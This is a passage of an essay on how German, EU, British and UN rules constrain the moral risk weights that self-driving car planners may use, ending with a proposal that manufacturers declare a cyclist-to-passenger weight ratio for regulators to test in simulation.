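Unlike the other candidates, a legislature can bind every manufacturer and owner at once, and it answers to voters under a constitution that protects minorities, at least in principle. Binding everyone removes the advantage of choosing a selfish setting. *According to Whose Morals?*, a study of decision-making software and the limits of the law, likewise concludes that moral programming needs legal and social legitimacy, and calls for a public framework based on principles.

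Legislatures act more slowly than companies, and they write laws in words, while a car's planning software requires numbers. Elected politicians can also neglect cyclists for the same reason a majority of voters can.

### What German and EU law lets a planner compute

Germany acted first, when its ethics commission issued 20 guidelines in 2017, including the ban on choosing between people by age. Its autonomous driving act followed in 2021. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* says these steps put Germany in the lead worldwide, and that the EU followed in August 2022.

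The German act puts human life first, so a planner may hit a parked car to avoid a person, and must not treat the two as equal. If every option endangers someone's life, the act allows "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (in the translation Hölzer uses). The planner can still count people and estimate how likely each is to die, but it can't weight the result by age or sex.

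The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, such as robotaxis, or on a fixed route. As adopted in 2022, it contains the German ban in almost the same words and adds a rule about passengers. The protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". For a planner that multiplies each person's risk by a weight, this amounts to a simple condition:

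weight on a life outside the car ≥ weight on a life inside it

A manufacturer could set the ratio at 1, 1.5 or 10, but not at 0.9, so the egoist end of the ethical knob would be illegal. The regulation also says that the car's strategy for avoiding or reducing a collision "should" take account of road users' vulnerability, which supports a ratio above 1 for cyclists without requiring any particular figure.

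The condition doesn't settle every dilemma. If a car can save its five passengers only by swerving and killing one pedestrian, a planner that weighs every life equally will swerve. A manufacturer could argue that weighing lives equally doesn't subordinate the pedestrian's life to anyone else's. A court might disagree, since the pedestrian would die to protect people inside the car.

The rules on passengers, personal characteristics and vulnerability all appear in the regulation's section on emergencies. For ordinary driving, the regulation requires the car to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". Taken literally, that would forbid accepting any risk to life to avoid delay. But the same list of requirements gives avoiding disruption to traffic as an example of suitable behaviour, so some risk must be lawful, though the regulation doesn't specify how much for a given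 delay.

The ban on personal characteristics can also make a car's estimate of who is in most danger less accurate. Read strictly, the ban excludes age even as evidence of frailty, yet an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision. It may still be justified, because cars recognise age unreliably and a correction for frailty could easily become a judgement about whose life is worth more.

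The EU regulation says a system must not "provide for" a weighting, which clearly covers a line of code that favours the young. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that nobody programmed to discriminate, such as a neural network that learned the same tendency from recordings. Hölzer distinguishes preferential treatment, in which designers consciously favour a group, from unequal treatment, which can also result from technical limits such as sensors that miss small children. He wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment to accept.

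In 2020, the Commission's own expert group had recommended a stricter rule, that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before. The 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, compared with a human-driven vehicle. This most naturally means total risk, which can fall while one group's risk rises. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 mainly concerned cars that park themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

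### Britain's draft principles

Britain comes closer to the expert group's recommendation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The UK government's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft statement of ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

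Under the sixth principle, cars should minimise risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, they should be considerate around people who are more at risk, including cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. This doesn't contradict the EU's ban on weighing personal characteristics. The ban applies when a car can't avoid endangering somebody's life, so a car may still slow down early because a child is on the pavement.

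The word "disproportionate" weakens the sixth draft principle by allowing some increases in a group's risk. Elsewhere in the document, the government writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out any increase. The principle also doesn't specify whether to judge an increase against the group's previous risk, the group's size or the benefit to everyone else.

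The government considered a numerical safety target but left it out. It argued that early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met one, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It also left explainability to other parts of the regulatory system. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had said automated cars should practise "transparent and risk-based decision taking", but the government did not make this a principle.

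Britain gave the public a more modest role. The government asked people what standard of safety they wanted and held six workshops in three locations. Participants moderately supported the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, and supported it more when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many found the phrase ambiguous. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of statistics. The workshops could therefore help a regulator decide what counts as considerate driving around a cyclist, but they would be less useful for choosing between weights of 1.5 and 2.

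### The United Nations, China and the United States

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The UK government expects the text to come into force in early 2027.

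The standard is similar to Britain's. A system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) shows that authorities will judge this less by fixed tests with a pass mark than by the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars on the road and its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer could use the safety case to explain how its cars divide risk between people, but the competent-driver standard doesn't specify how they should divide it.

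China and the United States both took part in the drafting. In January 2026, China's delegate described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The American delegate said the United States would publish the draft for public comment. These statements don't show how either country would treat moral weights.

The differences in wording could decide whether a fleet gets approval. In Goodall's example, a fleet kills 1,000 fewer car occupants a year than human drivers would, but 100 more pedestrians.

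| Standard | Would the fleet meet it? |
|---|---|
| EU regulation: no increase in the overall level of risk | Yes, if "overall" means the total |
| EU expert group: no increase for any category of road user | No |
| British draft: no disproportionate increase for any group | Depends on the meaning of "disproportionate" |
| UN: at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Depends on whether the comparison covers each group separately |

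### Who decides what the law leaves open

German law comes closest to requiring explicit weighing, because it demands a system that considers the importance of the interests at stake. Even so, a company could probably comply by showing that its car reliably avoids people before property, without producing any written weights. German and EU law clearly forbid some forms of weighing, but they let the manufacturer decide how to trade risk against delay and one person's risk against another's, provided that the car doesn't give people outside it lower priority than its occupants in an emergency. The EU regulation even requires the manufacturer to define the criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable, taking account of crash data and careful human driving.

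A legislature is the best candidate to set the limits, because only a binding rule stops companies and owners from competing to protect themselves. It could require each manufacturer to declare how much weight its cars give to an injury to a cyclist relative to one to a passenger, and authorise a regulator to set an acceptable range after consulting the public. The range would matter more than the exact figure because the car's risk estimates are rough.

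Britain's reasons for rejecting a numerical safety target apply much less to a declared ratio. A regulator needs data from many millions of miles of driving to find out whether a fleet has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it can check a ratio before any car carries a passenger, by testing how the software passes thousands of simulated cyclists. If a company declares a ratio of 2 and its cars leave cyclists no more room than a ratio of 0.5 would imply, the regulator can refuse approval.
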